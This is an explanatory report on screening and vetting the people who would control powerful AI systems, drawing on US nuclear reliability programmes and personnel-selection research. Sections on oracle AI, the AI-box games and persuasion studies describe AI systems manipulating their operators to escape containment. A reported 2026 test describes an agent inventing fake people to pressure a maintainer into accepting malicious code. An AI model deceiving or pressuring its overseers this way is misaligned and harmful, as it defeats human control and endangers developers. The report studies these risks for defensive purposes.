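# Choosing and vetting the people who would control a powerful AI, and the risks of leaving control to a few

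## Who would hold authority over a powerful AI, and how could they fail?

Engineers decide what an AI system learns and which instructions it follows, managers decide who may use it, and directors and governments can overrule the managers. Who holds these roles seldom matters for software like a payroll program, but it matters more as AI systems become more capable, because someone who controls a system that does the work of thousands of skilled people no longer needs thousands of people to cooperate.

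Nuclear forces, spy agencies, airlines and space agencies have long screened people for critical posts, using methods from credit checks to personality tests, and their screening has sometimes failed. How much a company or government could borrow from them for AI depends on who holds authority over the system and how those people might fail.

### The operators

An operator is a person with authority to change, direct, release or shut down a powerful AI system. Operators range from a night-shift engineer to a head of state, so it helps to group them by what each can do.

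| Authority | Who usually holds it | What misuse could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the training or the standing instructions | Research engineers, and the staff who write the model's rules of conduct | Building in a hidden preference for one person or group |
| Copy the model weights | Some infrastructure and security engineers, some researchers | Handing the whole model to a rival or a foreign state |
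| Approve release | Safety reviewers, product heads, the chief executive | Releasing a system that failed its tests, or keeping a strong one for private use |
| Order a shutdown | On-call engineers, security chiefs, outside testers, sometimes officials | Leaving a dangerous system running |
| Direct all of the above | Executives, directors, ministers, heads of state | Ordering any of these acts with every appearance of right |

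Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model and needs only enough computers to run it. Unlike most thefts, copying leaves the owner with no visible loss, and no one can undo it.

In practice the groups overlap, and their boundaries shift. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with OpenAI, one of the frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable general models). They said that anyone there who could open the company's code could also see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI responded, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, that the shared code store does not hold the weights and that stricter controls protect the most sensitive work. If both accounts are right, many people could learn how the models work,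 but far fewer could steal one.

Not all operators work for the company. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, what Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* described as "employee-like access", though not to the designs of its models. People outside the company can also have the authority to shut down an AI. According to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, noticed odd network traffic during a trial in July 2026, stopped it, and disabled access to the most capable models within roughly an hour. Thubron also mentions a bipartisan bill that would extend this authority to US federal officials by giving the government an AI "kill switch".

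### Four ways to fail

An operator may simply do the job badly, through illness, drink, exhaustion, ignorance or poor judgement. Malice plays no part in it. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported emails in which staff worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. If the staff were right, managers who wanted no harm at all had left a door open. (OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security.)

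Insiders betray an organisation when they misuse their authorised access, whether by choice, under pressure or for an outside party. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge describes a classic insider case, but no court has convicted him. The reported firing of three OpenAI safety researchers is less clear. Mint reported that OpenAI fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but the three dispute that account and say they had been pressing for more cooperation on safety across the industry. An employer and an employee can disagree in good faith about which of them broke the trust, and an employer with something to hide has a motive to call a whistleblower a traitor.

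A third kind of operator is loyal but gets deceived, perhaps by a foreign intelligence service, a criminal or a friend with an agenda. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that foreign spies are targeting AI companies and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA in response. The AI system itself may also deceive the operator. The older institutions have no real precedent for this, since a warhead cannot communicate with the officer who guards it.

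The remaining failure is abuse of authority by its rightful holder. Suppose a chief executive with an undisputed right to set a model's instructions orders the engineers to make it quietly favour his political allies. He needs no unauthorised access to do this. The engineers who carry out the order are doing their jobs, and any engineer who refuses is formally insubordinate.

### What screening can reach

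Vetting means checking a person's history, associations, finances and conduct before and during sensitive work. Psychological profiling means using tests, interviews and observation to estimate someone's traits and likely conduct. An institution can use either one to "select out" people with disqualifying problems, such as an applicant who lied about a criminal record. It can also use either to "select in", which means looking among the acceptable candidates for those with the qualities a role needs. A space agency, for example, might look for people who stay even-tempered in a cramped cabin for months.

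These tools work best against impairment and betrayal. A drinking problem, unexplained cash or a lasting grievance leaves traces that an investigator can find, and someone senior to the person can then refuse or withdraw access. Nuclear forces also run standing reliability programmes to keep monitoring people after certifying them. The tools are less effective against manipulation. Vetting can uncover obvious weaknesses, such as debts or a secret that invites blackmail, but a skilled manipulator can also exploit kindness or a sense of duty, which no sensible employer would screen out.

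Screening helps least against abuse by the person who rightfully holds authority. Somebody has to run the check and act on the result, and a founder with voting control or an elected president may have nobody above them who can do either. The person may also not show, or even have, any wish to misuse power until they hold it. Limits on the authority itself help more, such as a second signature, a board that has the practical power to dismiss the chief executive, or a law that specifies which orders engineers must refuse.

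Subordinates can betray the trust placed in them, rightful superiors can abuse their authority, and a remedy for either problem can make the other worse. A company that screens its engineers hard for loyalty and discretion will probably have fewer leaks, but it may also have fewer people who would refuse an improper order from the top or tell anyone about it.

### An early statement of the problem

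Philosophers worked on a version of this problem before any AI was powerful enough to make it urgent. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) asked whether people could control an Oracle AI, a seemingly very cautious design that acts in the world only by answering questions, if it came to exceed human intelligence. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

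The people who question an oracle AI are part of the danger. Its answers change the world only when a person acts on them, so that person becomes the weakest point in its containment. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that the first group to succeed in building an oracle would gain immense power, which gives every group a motive to hurry, and hurried operators skip checks. Operators who want power are also easier to manipulate, because the system can offer it to them. Altruistic operators can be manipulated too. If a doctor longs to end malaria, an oracle could offer her the cure in exchange for slightly looser restrictions, and she might accept faster than a cynic would, because people die each day she delays.

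The argument has two independent parts. The part about manipulation assumes a system with its own aims and a good understanding of people, and in 2012 it was supported only by reasoning. The part about power and haste requires neither assumption. Even a perfectly obedient oracle would be dangerous if it were controlled by an ambitious group racing its rivals, because the danger would come from the group. Good motives are therefore little assurance when choosing operators. Operators should also be patient and somewhat indifferent to power, and even then a race would put pressure on them.

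### The gatekeeper games

The best-known test of how easily an AI could talk its way past a determined person is also one of the least scientific. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, kept meeting people who thought it was enough to seal an AI in a box and let it communicate only with its makers. He offered to play the AI in a text chat against anyone who felt sure they would refuse to let it out. The sceptic played the gatekeeper and would collect a small sum for refusing. Yudkowsky won both the first game, played for $10, and the second, played for $20.

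Under the rules Yudkowsky then wrote down, the person playing the AI may not bribe or threaten the gatekeeper in real life, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release by accident does not count. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, at least two hours in the early games, but may resist by any means, including refusing without giving reasons. Other rules favor the AI's player, who dictates the result of any test the gatekeeper pretends to run. The gatekeeper must also decide alone, without advice from real friends. Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers only as a variant for others to try, so his games are evidence only about a lone operator.

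These games are thin evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome, because he expected critics who read a transcript to insist that the argument could never have worked on them. As a result, nobody can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers or judge whether it would work on trained staff. He later played three more games for larger stakes, won one, lost two and stopped. The gatekeeper who lost said afterwards that he had intended not to care about the money, and that he doubted the method would work on anyone with a real motive to win. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, also informally reported further wins by a different player.

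Prisons give sceptics another reason to doubt the results of the games. According to the essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, guards seldom release prisoners voluntarily, even prisoners cleverer than themselves. This is a fair objection when the persuader is human, because a guard has a duty, colleagues and a job to lose, and a hobbyist in a chat room has none of these. But it doesn't apply to a system that persuades better than any prisoner, and researchers can test whether such systems exist.

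### Persuasion in 2026

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The team, mostly from AISI and Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the central comparison, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

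The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters they had coached for the rematch fell from 4.1 points to zero. Accuracy counted for little, since participants who received more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

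These findings may not apply directly to operators. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters on which they had no duty to hold firm, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. But an operator who was persuaded only briefly could still approve releasing a model or copying its weights elsewhere, and later regret would not undo that. Hackenburg and colleagues list the people who audit AI systems among the possible targets of a system with the wrong aims. Their result on speed suggests an easy precaution, which is to make a system that seeks approval write briefly and wait, though nobody has yet shown that this protects a trained operator.

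Persuasion becomes manipulation when it bypasses a person's reasoning instead of appealing to it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested for manipulation with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The model used manipulative tactics when researchers prompted it to, and it changed what participants believed and did. But how often it used these tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. A company that counts suspicious phrases in a model's output may therefore learn little about whether the model is swaying its staff.

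The AISI trial of July 2026 came closer to testing a real gatekeeper. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when the maintainer objected, the agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair". AISI had switched the safeguards off and left the internet connected. In a statement quoted in SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests*, its researchers conceded that their design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The maintainer, who could decide whether to accept the code but had no authority over the AI, rejected the code.

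## How do nuclear programmes decide whom to trust?

The United States has two schemes for deciding who may work with its nuclear weapons. The armed services run the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which dates from the early 1960s, for the crews, guards and technicians around finished weapons. The Energy Department, which builds and maintains the warheads, runs the Human Reliability Program (HRP). Both require more than a security clearance, which gives access to secrets and often lasts for years. A supervisor can suspend a worker's PRP or HRP certification, and with it their access to weapons, the same day because of a new prescription or a death in the family.

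### A lieutenant on a missile crew

Suppose the Air Force wants a lieutenant to join a crew that launches land-based missiles. Her commander follows the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended May 2022).

The department sorts nuclear jobs into two classes. People in critical positions, such as launch crews, have both access to a weapon and technical knowledge of it, can cause a launch, or control the codes and messages that authorise one. Technical knowledge means knowing enough to tamper with a weapon in a way that normal monitoring could miss. People in controlled positions either have access to weapons without that knowledge, as crane operators do, or guard them while armed. Cooks and clerks on the same bases need no certification.

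The lieutenant needs eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, based on a background investigation that closed within the past five years. (A controlled position needs only Secret.) If her investigation is out of date, the commander can grant interim certification, provided that a new investigation is under way and she has passed every other check. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) notes that interim holders work under limits. For example, two of them may not work together to satisfy the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon.

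A military doctor, or someone with special training, then reads her health records, including any mental health records. The reviewer evaluates her in person only if the records are inadequate, and calls in a mental health specialist only if something suggests one is needed. The department does not require a personality test.

Next the commander reads her personnel file and interviews her, which he may not do as part of a routine welcome briefing. He must be satisfied that she is dependable, emotionally stable, honest and loyal to the United States, and that she has a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Most of these standards serve to screen out unsuitable people, but the last comes closer to selecting for willingness to do the job. An officer who doubted that she could ever launch a missile would presumably fail it. Under PRP, commanders therefore look for people who will carry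 out a proper order and will not act without one.

The department gives the commander nine areas of concern to weigh, from debt to misuse of computers, with mitigating circumstances for each. Unexplained wealth counts against a candidate, for example, but debts from a divorce or a medical emergency may not. A few things disqualify her automatically, such as drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, ever having taken a drug that can cause flashbacks, or the commander's loss of confidence in her. Otherwise he makes what the department calls an "overall common sense judgment". That discretion lets him act on a well-founded worry before he can prove anything, but a commander who is short of crew members can also talk himself into forgiving too much.

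### Watching her afterwards

After certification, observation continues for as long as the lieutenant holds the job. She must report anything about herself or her certified colleagues that might affect reliability, and she agrees to let officials look at her medical, police, employment and credit records. In Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its personnel reliability program*, Colonel Zannis Pappas described a network of commanders, medical staff, personnel offices and peers that monitors people on and off duty. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. People in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations about espionage.

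If a lieutenant's father dies and she stops sleeping, her commander can suspend her from nuclear duties without accusing her of anything. The suspension can last up to three months, and the commander can extend it three months at a time, up to a total of one year. Signs of suicidal behaviour lead to suspension until a mental health professional has assessed her, and an alcohol-related incident leads to at least a suspension. The Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5510.35C* (2016) dropped temporary decertification as a separate category.

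A commander who decides to decertify someone gives them written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the case. If that official agrees, the person loses the post and the decision stays on their permanent record. They can return only if the original problem has gone, the head of their service approves and they pass the whole screening again. If the problem was an alcohol use disorder, they first need intensive treatment, a year of aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation. The department tells each service to provide due process, but the review it prescribes is done within the chain of command.

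These rules have changed little since 2022. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints the 2022 text with additions. It extends the programme to the Space Force, is meant to help commanders decide faster, and requires certified military personnel to take a drug test every calendar year.

The US Department of Defense must also ensure that NATO allies whose personnel have access to US nuclear weapons run a national programme equivalent to PRP. Other nuclear powers may use a different model, and these allies' adoption of the American one is not independent evidence that it works, because the US insisted on it.

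### A technician at a weapons plant

The US Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* explains that the department created the Human Reliability Program (HRP) in 2004 by merging two older schemes. The current regulations are in Title 10, Part 712 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Human Reliability Program* (2004). They cover people who work on nuclear explosives, have access to the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material, or know the weak points in the protection of shipments. Before managers add any other kind of post, they must consider whether better physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary, and adopt those controls if practicable. AI companies could easily copy this step, since an engineer who cannot access the model weights needs less monitoring.

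Suppose a technician applies for a job handling warheads. She needs the department's "Q" clearance, and for some posts she must also pass a counterintelligence evaluation. A doctor examines her, and a clinical psychologist gives her a standard psychological test, then a semi-structured interview in which the psychologist can follow up on her answers. Both must have a written analysis of the job's tasks before they start, because a trait that is harmless at a desk may be dangerous beside high explosives.

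Certification lasts at most 12 months. Each year her supervisor reviews her conduct, the doctor sees her again, the psychologist interviews her, a manager weighs the results and a security specialist goes through her file. She also repeats her training, which, according to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, covers recognising and responding to unusual behaviour. She retakes the psychologist's written test at least every third year. If she is off sick for five days in a row, she must see one of the medical staff in person before she returns to normal duties.

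She takes drug and alcohol tests before she starts, then random ones at least once every 12 months. She has two hours to appear, and failing to turn up counts as a refusal. A breath-alcohol reading of 0.02 per cent, a quarter of the usual American drink-driving limit, sends her home for 24 hours. Staff who work on nuclear explosives may not drink in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. Managers can also order tests after an accident, or when two of them agree there is reasonable suspicion.

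The Energy Department does much more psychological testing than the armed services do. The missile officer may never meet a psychologist if her records are complete and raise no concern, while the technician meets one every year. Both departments watch behaviour, but the military relies mainly on a commander who sees his people often, and the Energy Department adds a specialist who looks for problems a supervisor might miss. The specialist's value depends on how well psychological tests predict conduct. The two departments also differ on details such as past drug use. Past use of LSD would bar the officer for life, but the technician could apply five years after her last dose if she has had no recent flashbacks.

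### Removal and appeal

A supervisor who reasonably believes that a technician is unreliable must stop her work at once and keep her out of areas that hold nuclear material, even under escort. Under the regulations, this temporary removal is a precaution. It is not a finding against her, nor in itself a reason to cut her pay. Protecting her pay matters because people who expect to lose their wages have a strong reason to hide a drinking problem or a panic attack.

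A senior manager who wants to revoke a worker's certification has to give the reasons in writing. She then has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing she can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question those who have spoken against her, within the limits of secrecy. Either side can ask an under secretary to review the judge's decision.

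The rules still favour the department. She has to show that the revocation was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify her return. The judge ignores any evidence that she has reformed since, and must resolve doubts against her. These rules rest on the view that a mistaken removal does far less harm than a mistaken certification, so some harmless people will lose their posts. An AI company that took the same view of engineers who can copy its best model would also need an outside hearing, so that managers could not remove a whistleblower simply by calling him unreliable.

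HRP's legal standing has been less settled than its procedures. The Department of Energy (2023) made technical amendments to Part 712. In May 2026, the department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) proposed to let many of its regulations expire unless officials extended them. Most would have lapsed after one year, but HRP's would have lasted five because the department judged that the programme helped protect staff, facilities and materials. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew the rule on July 9 after adverse comments, but a companion proposal leaves it free to try again.

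### How many people lose certification

The best-known public figures on PRP come from GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a letter from the US Congress's audit office to the defence secretary. PRP covered about 66,500 people in 1990, including 1,800 civilians. For several years before the letter, fewer than 4 per cent a year permanently lost their certification, or fewer than about 2,700 people at the programme's 1990 size. The reasons included substance abuse, negligence, conviction for a serious offence and poor physical or mental health, but GAO did not give figures for each.

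The services must still send the Pentagon an annual count of certified and decertified people, with the reasons. But the department's recommended form doesn't cover suspensions, and certification ends when someone moves to a job that does not need it. A commander could therefore suspend a troublesome sergeant and arrange a transfer without adding to the count of decertifications. Counts can also overstate reliability problems. *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001), a study of removals from one of HRP's predecessors between 1992 and 2000, had to separate these problems from other reasons people left.

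GAO also checked how carefully officials screened people. Its staff visited four nuclear sites and sampled records at random at three of them. They found that commanders had certified people despite drink-driving convictions or admitted drug use. At one site, 6 of the 54 personnel files recorded drug use before service, nearly all of it marijuana. One of the six men had told interviewers that he used it 20 to 30 times at school. The files did not explain why commanders had decided to overlook these things, so nobody could tell whether they had weighed them carefully or approved people without much thought. This was more damaging than the convictions and drug use themselves, which many employers would not mind and which do not show that a dangerous person was near a weapon.

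Some sites also gave no formal training to the staff who gathered information for commanders. The Army repeated background investigations for everyone in critical positions, the Air Force repeated them only for its military personnel, and the Navy did not repeat them. In 1989, a contractor had already pointed out most of GAO's concerns.

Peer reporting was the weakest part of the system. A senior Pentagon official told GAO that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to a problem, and the rules at the time did not require them. In one Navy case, a man killed himself on guard duty after talking about suicide and reincarnation. His fellow servicemen had not reported it because he was always "joking around". In another, peers knew that a man carried an unauthorised handgun, drank heavily and said he had no problem with killing. He killed three people and then himself.

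The department's rules now address much of this. They require a new investigation every five years for everyone in PRP, give commanders more detailed criteria and make reporting on colleagues a duty. GAO's review was small and is more than thirty years old, so it is weak evidence about the quality of screening today. But the Air Force found in 2014 that a duty to report is hard to enforce.

### The cheating at Malmstrom

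In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests, some by texting each other answers. By the end of the month it had suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews. Investigators had found the cheating by accident while looking into illegal drug possession.

The officers needed 90 per cent to pass, but many believed they needed a perfect score because commanders used the results to decide promotions. Many of those who cheated could probably have passed honestly. A better interview or background check probably wouldn't have identified them beforehand, since their motive came from the way their superiors ran the tests. The duty to report could have exposed the cheating, because dozens of certified officers knew about it, but reporting it would have meant turning in their friends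 and, in many cases, themselves.

The Air Force removed nine commanders that March, and the head of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force also began grading the tests pass or fail, so that a perfect score no longer helped anyone's career, and gave missile crews extra pay. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered reviews of the whole nuclear force, and they found too much inspection and micromanagement. In January 2015 the Department of Defense reissued its PRP manual, which makes the commander solely accountable for judging fitness and forbids the services to add their own requirements.

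Pass-or-fail grading is the most convincing of these changes, because it removed the reason to cheat. The case for giving commanders more discretion is weaker, because the pressure to cheat at Malmstrom had come from commanders, although a commander who knows his officers can judge them better than a checklist can.

The episode also helps to explain why a low rate of decertification is hard to interpret. The rate could be low because the first screening worked. It could equally be low because colleagues kept quiet, commanders needed their crews and troubled people had learned that they would lose their jobs if they were honest. Malmstrom's launch crews looked reliable at the start of January 2014, but by the end of the month the Air Force had suspended nearly half of them, because it had learned more about them and not because they had changed.

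Only evidence that does not depend on colleagues or commanders can distinguish between the two explanations. Random drug tests and investigators from outside the unit provide some of it. The tests catch drug users whether or not anyone reports them, but no comparable test exists for a private grievance or a secret approach from a foreign spy.

### The people above the programme

Under the US Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), a commander who certifies others must also be certified, but the reviewing official above the commander need not be, unless that official's other duties require it. High rank alone does not exempt an officer. For example, the head of US Strategic Command certifies generals and admirals who serve as emergency action officers on airborne launch-control aircraft, if no other programme covers them.

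The manual applies only to the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the president, the one person who can order the use of nuclear weapons. No commander checks the president's finances or drinking. There is a good democratic reason for this, since any official who could decertify a president could overrule the voters. The US Constitution does let the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unfit, and Congress can impeach. But none of these officials applies a reliability standard or conducts a yearly review, and the cabinet members owe their jobs to the president they would be judging.

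## What do psychological profiles measure, and how well do they predict conduct?

The Energy Department relies on psychologists to help certify nuclear workers, but most of the evidence on what questionnaires and interviews can reveal comes from ordinary employers such as shops and telephone companies. These employers test far more people than any weapons plant and can compare people's scores with their later conduct.

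### The instruments

Psychologists use clinical inventories to look for signs of mental disorder. The best known is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), whose current version consists of 335 true-or-false statements about moods, habits and beliefs. The psychologist compares a candidate's answers with those of the general population, and a high score on a scale such as paranoia is a reason to ask more questions. Some scales flag careless answers or implausible claims of virtue. The MMPI is meant for ruling candidates out, and a normal profile doesn't show that someone is honest or wise.

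Ordinary personality questionnaires measure traits that everyone has to some degree. Most cover the "Big Five": conscientiousness, emotional stability, agreeableness, extraversion and openness to experience. A rival model called HEXACO adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. People who score low on it tend to score high on dark traits such as narcissism. Honesty-humility looks like the most relevant trait for an operator of a powerful AI, since it concerns how someone treats people they could safely exploit. However, the questionnaire relies on people to describe their own honesty accurately.

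Employers use integrity tests to predict theft and other misconduct. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) describes two kinds. Overt tests contain direct questions about attitudes to dishonesty and sometimes about past thefts. In personality-based tests, the purpose is disguised and the questions are about traits such as dependability and self-control.

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers against a written guide. In a situational exercise, candidates do something resembling the job while trained observers watch. For example, an AI company could give a candidate for an on-call post a simulated emergency in which a senior manager presses her to leave a misbehaving system running. Employers call a series of such exercises an assessment centre. Colleagues can also rate one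 another, and unlike interviewers, they have usually seen each other tired, bored and under pressure.

### What a correlation of 0.3 allows

Psychologists measure how well a test predicts conduct with a validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and some later outcome. It is 0 if the scores are useless and 1 if they predict the outcome perfectly. Most of the methods above have coefficients between 0.1 and 0.4.

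Suppose a company tests its applicants and the scores correlate 0.3 with how well managers would later rate them. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people who score in the upper half will perform in the upper half, compared with about 40 of every 100 who score in the lower half. A company that hires only the top tenth of scorers will get staff whose average performance is better than that of about 70 of every 100 applicants. That improvement is useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people a year.

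The same test is a weak guide to how any one person will perform. A candidate who outscores 98 per cent of applicants still has roughly one chance in four of performing below average. Squaring the correlation shows that the scores account for only 9 per cent of the variation in performance. An AI company choosing five people to control its best model doesn't get the benefit of averaging over hundreds of hires.

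For two decades, most psychologists took their figures for how well hiring methods predict job performance from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated those figures, and most were lower.

| Method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
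|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability questionnaire | Not listed | 0.09 |
| Peer ratings | 0.49 | Too little information to revise |

Structured interviews now rank first, and unstructured ones predict less than half as well. Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, note that the revised figures generally favour methods whose content fits the job. Even among questionnaires, those that ask how people behave at work predict better than those that ask how they behave in general. The figure rises from 0.19 to 0.25 for conscientiousness and from 0.09 to 0.23 for emotional stability.

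An older estimate of how well peer ratings predict conduct is high, but it may not hold for security work. Congress's auditors found that colleagues in nuclear units rarely reported one another. People may rate a friend candidly for a researcher but still protect him when an honest answer could get him fired.

### Why the estimates fell

An airline that hires only pilots who score above 80 on a test never finds out how those who scored 40 would have flown. Psychologists call this problem range restriction. It makes the test look less predictive than it is, because the airline can only measure the performance of pilots with similar scores. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and performance upwards, but Sackett and colleagues argue that they have adjusted it much too far.

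In the older data, the raw correlation between structured interview scores and managers' ratings was 0.28. Researchers raised it to 0.37 to correct for unreliability in the ratings, then to 0.51 to correct for range restriction, which occurs when the people studied have less varied scores than the applicants. But they had estimated the second correction from a small subset of studies and applied it to all of them, including studies of people already in their jobs. Those employees had usually been hired by some other route, so their interview scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores would have, and those studies needed little correction.

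If an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants, the spread of test scores among those hired shrinks by 40 per cent, but it normally shrinks by at most 10 per cent if the employer uses another method that correlates 0.5 or less with the test. Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the correction wherever they found no good basis for it. They admit that they had used the faulty approaches in their own research and taught them to their students.

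Other psychologists object that the estimates are too low because they include no correction for studies of current employees. They may be right, but the difference seems small. When Sackett and colleagues restored a modest correction, no method's estimate rose by more than 0.04.

An employer can avoid the problem entirely by hiring people regardless of their scores. Few are willing to, but the US military did it once, in the Second World War. According to SIOP, the American society for industrial and organisational psychology, it sent 1,143 men to pilot training whatever their test results, although 42 per cent would normally have failed to qualify. The men with higher scores were more likely to finish and had fewer accidents. But the tests included measures of reaction time and finger dexterity, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on character screening for people who handle nuclear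 weapons.

### The dispute over integrity tests

The figure for integrity tests fell for a different reason. Under a contract for the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, Ones and colleagues gathered 665 correlations covering more than 576,000 data points for *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). Their main result was a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, drawn from 23 studies in which job applicants took a test and their managers rated them later.

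How well the tests predicted misconduct depended heavily on how researchers measured it. The tests correlated 0.58 with misdeeds that people admitted to and 0.32 with misdeeds that somebody else recorded. Among current employees, overt tests correlated 0.99 with admissions of general misconduct. No psychological test predicts conduct that well. More likely, people who tell a questionnaire that petty theft is normal will also admit to petty theft a few minutes later. In the studies closest to real hiring, which followed applicants and used outside records, overt tests correlated 0.39 with general misconduct but only 0.13 with theft. Undetected thefts probably lower the correlation with theft, but Ones and colleagues calculated that correcting for even very unreliable records would raise it only to about 0.20.

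Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, repeated the analysis with stricter rules about which studies to include. Across 104 studies, test scores had a correlation of 0.15 with job performance and 0.32 with misconduct. Again, the correlation with misconduct depended on how misconduct was measured. It was 0.42 for self-reports and 0.15 for employee records. The correlation with job performance was 0.27 in studies by companies that publish integrity tests and 0.12 in studies by other researchers.

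Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt objected in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that Van Iddekinge's new analysis covered only part of the evidence. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 per cent of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Test publishers own many of the original data sets, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Sackett and colleagues put the two estimates for job performance at 0.44 and 0.18, could not explain the gap, and averaged them. The 0.31 in the table is that average, and an AI company would be unwise to treat it as a measurement.

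### Faking, and the step from petty theft to sabotage

Many applicants describe themselves as better than they are because they want the job. Ones and colleagues suspected this when the near-perfect correlation between test scores and admitted misconduct fell to 0.46 among applicants, who had more to lose by confessing.

The best estimates of how well the tests predict conduct come from real applicants, so they already include the average effect of faking. But one trained spy among thousands of applicants would hardly change a correlation, even if he fooled the test completely, and he is the person a security officer most wants to catch. Hiring only the top scorers can make things worse, since skilled fakers will be among them. Situational exercises and long observation are harder to fake, because keeping up an act for months takes far more effort than ticking the right boxes for an hour.

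The larger problem is that researchers have checked these tests against lateness, absence, drug use and petty theft, while espionage and sabotage are too rare for anyone to calculate a useful correlation. A company can't safely assume that the tests detect a general dishonesty of which espionage is an extreme form. In the figures from Ones and colleagues, the tests predict theft much less well than general misconduct, and copying a model's weights for a foreign state is much further from ordinary misconduct than theft is. A careful spy would probably be punctual, sober and pleasant to work with. Because spies and saboteurs are so rare, even a fairly good test would mostly flag harmless people.

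These studies are even less informative about a rightful superior who abuses his authority. Most measure success by managers' ratings, and managers tend to like people who do what they are told. A high score might therefore predict that an engineer will follow an improper order. The evidence on clerks and sales staff also provides little basis for predicting how a chief executive would behave.

### The OSS assessment stations

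The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), America's intelligence agency in the Second World War and the forerunner of the CIA, tried to avoid the weaknesses of questionnaires by watching people under strain. At first it had recruited without uniform screening. According to *Assessment Center Methodology Within the Central Intelligence Agency* (Mooney, 1979), a mission behind enemy lines helped to change that. The recruiters had picked men connected with a gang of contract killers, on the theory that a dirty job needs a dirty man. The mission failed, and many of the team died.

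From the end of 1943, psychologists and psychiatrists took recruits in groups of about 18 to a country estate outside Washington for three days. The recruits lived under false names and had to keep up invented life stories while the staff tried to catch them out. In one exercise, a group with no appointed leader had to get heavy objects across a brook. In another, a recruit had ten minutes to get two helpers to build a large wooden frame, without knowing that the helpers were staff members told to obstruct and mock him. The staff cared more about whether he kept his temper than about the frame. He also had to defend a cover story under hostile questioning in a bright light.

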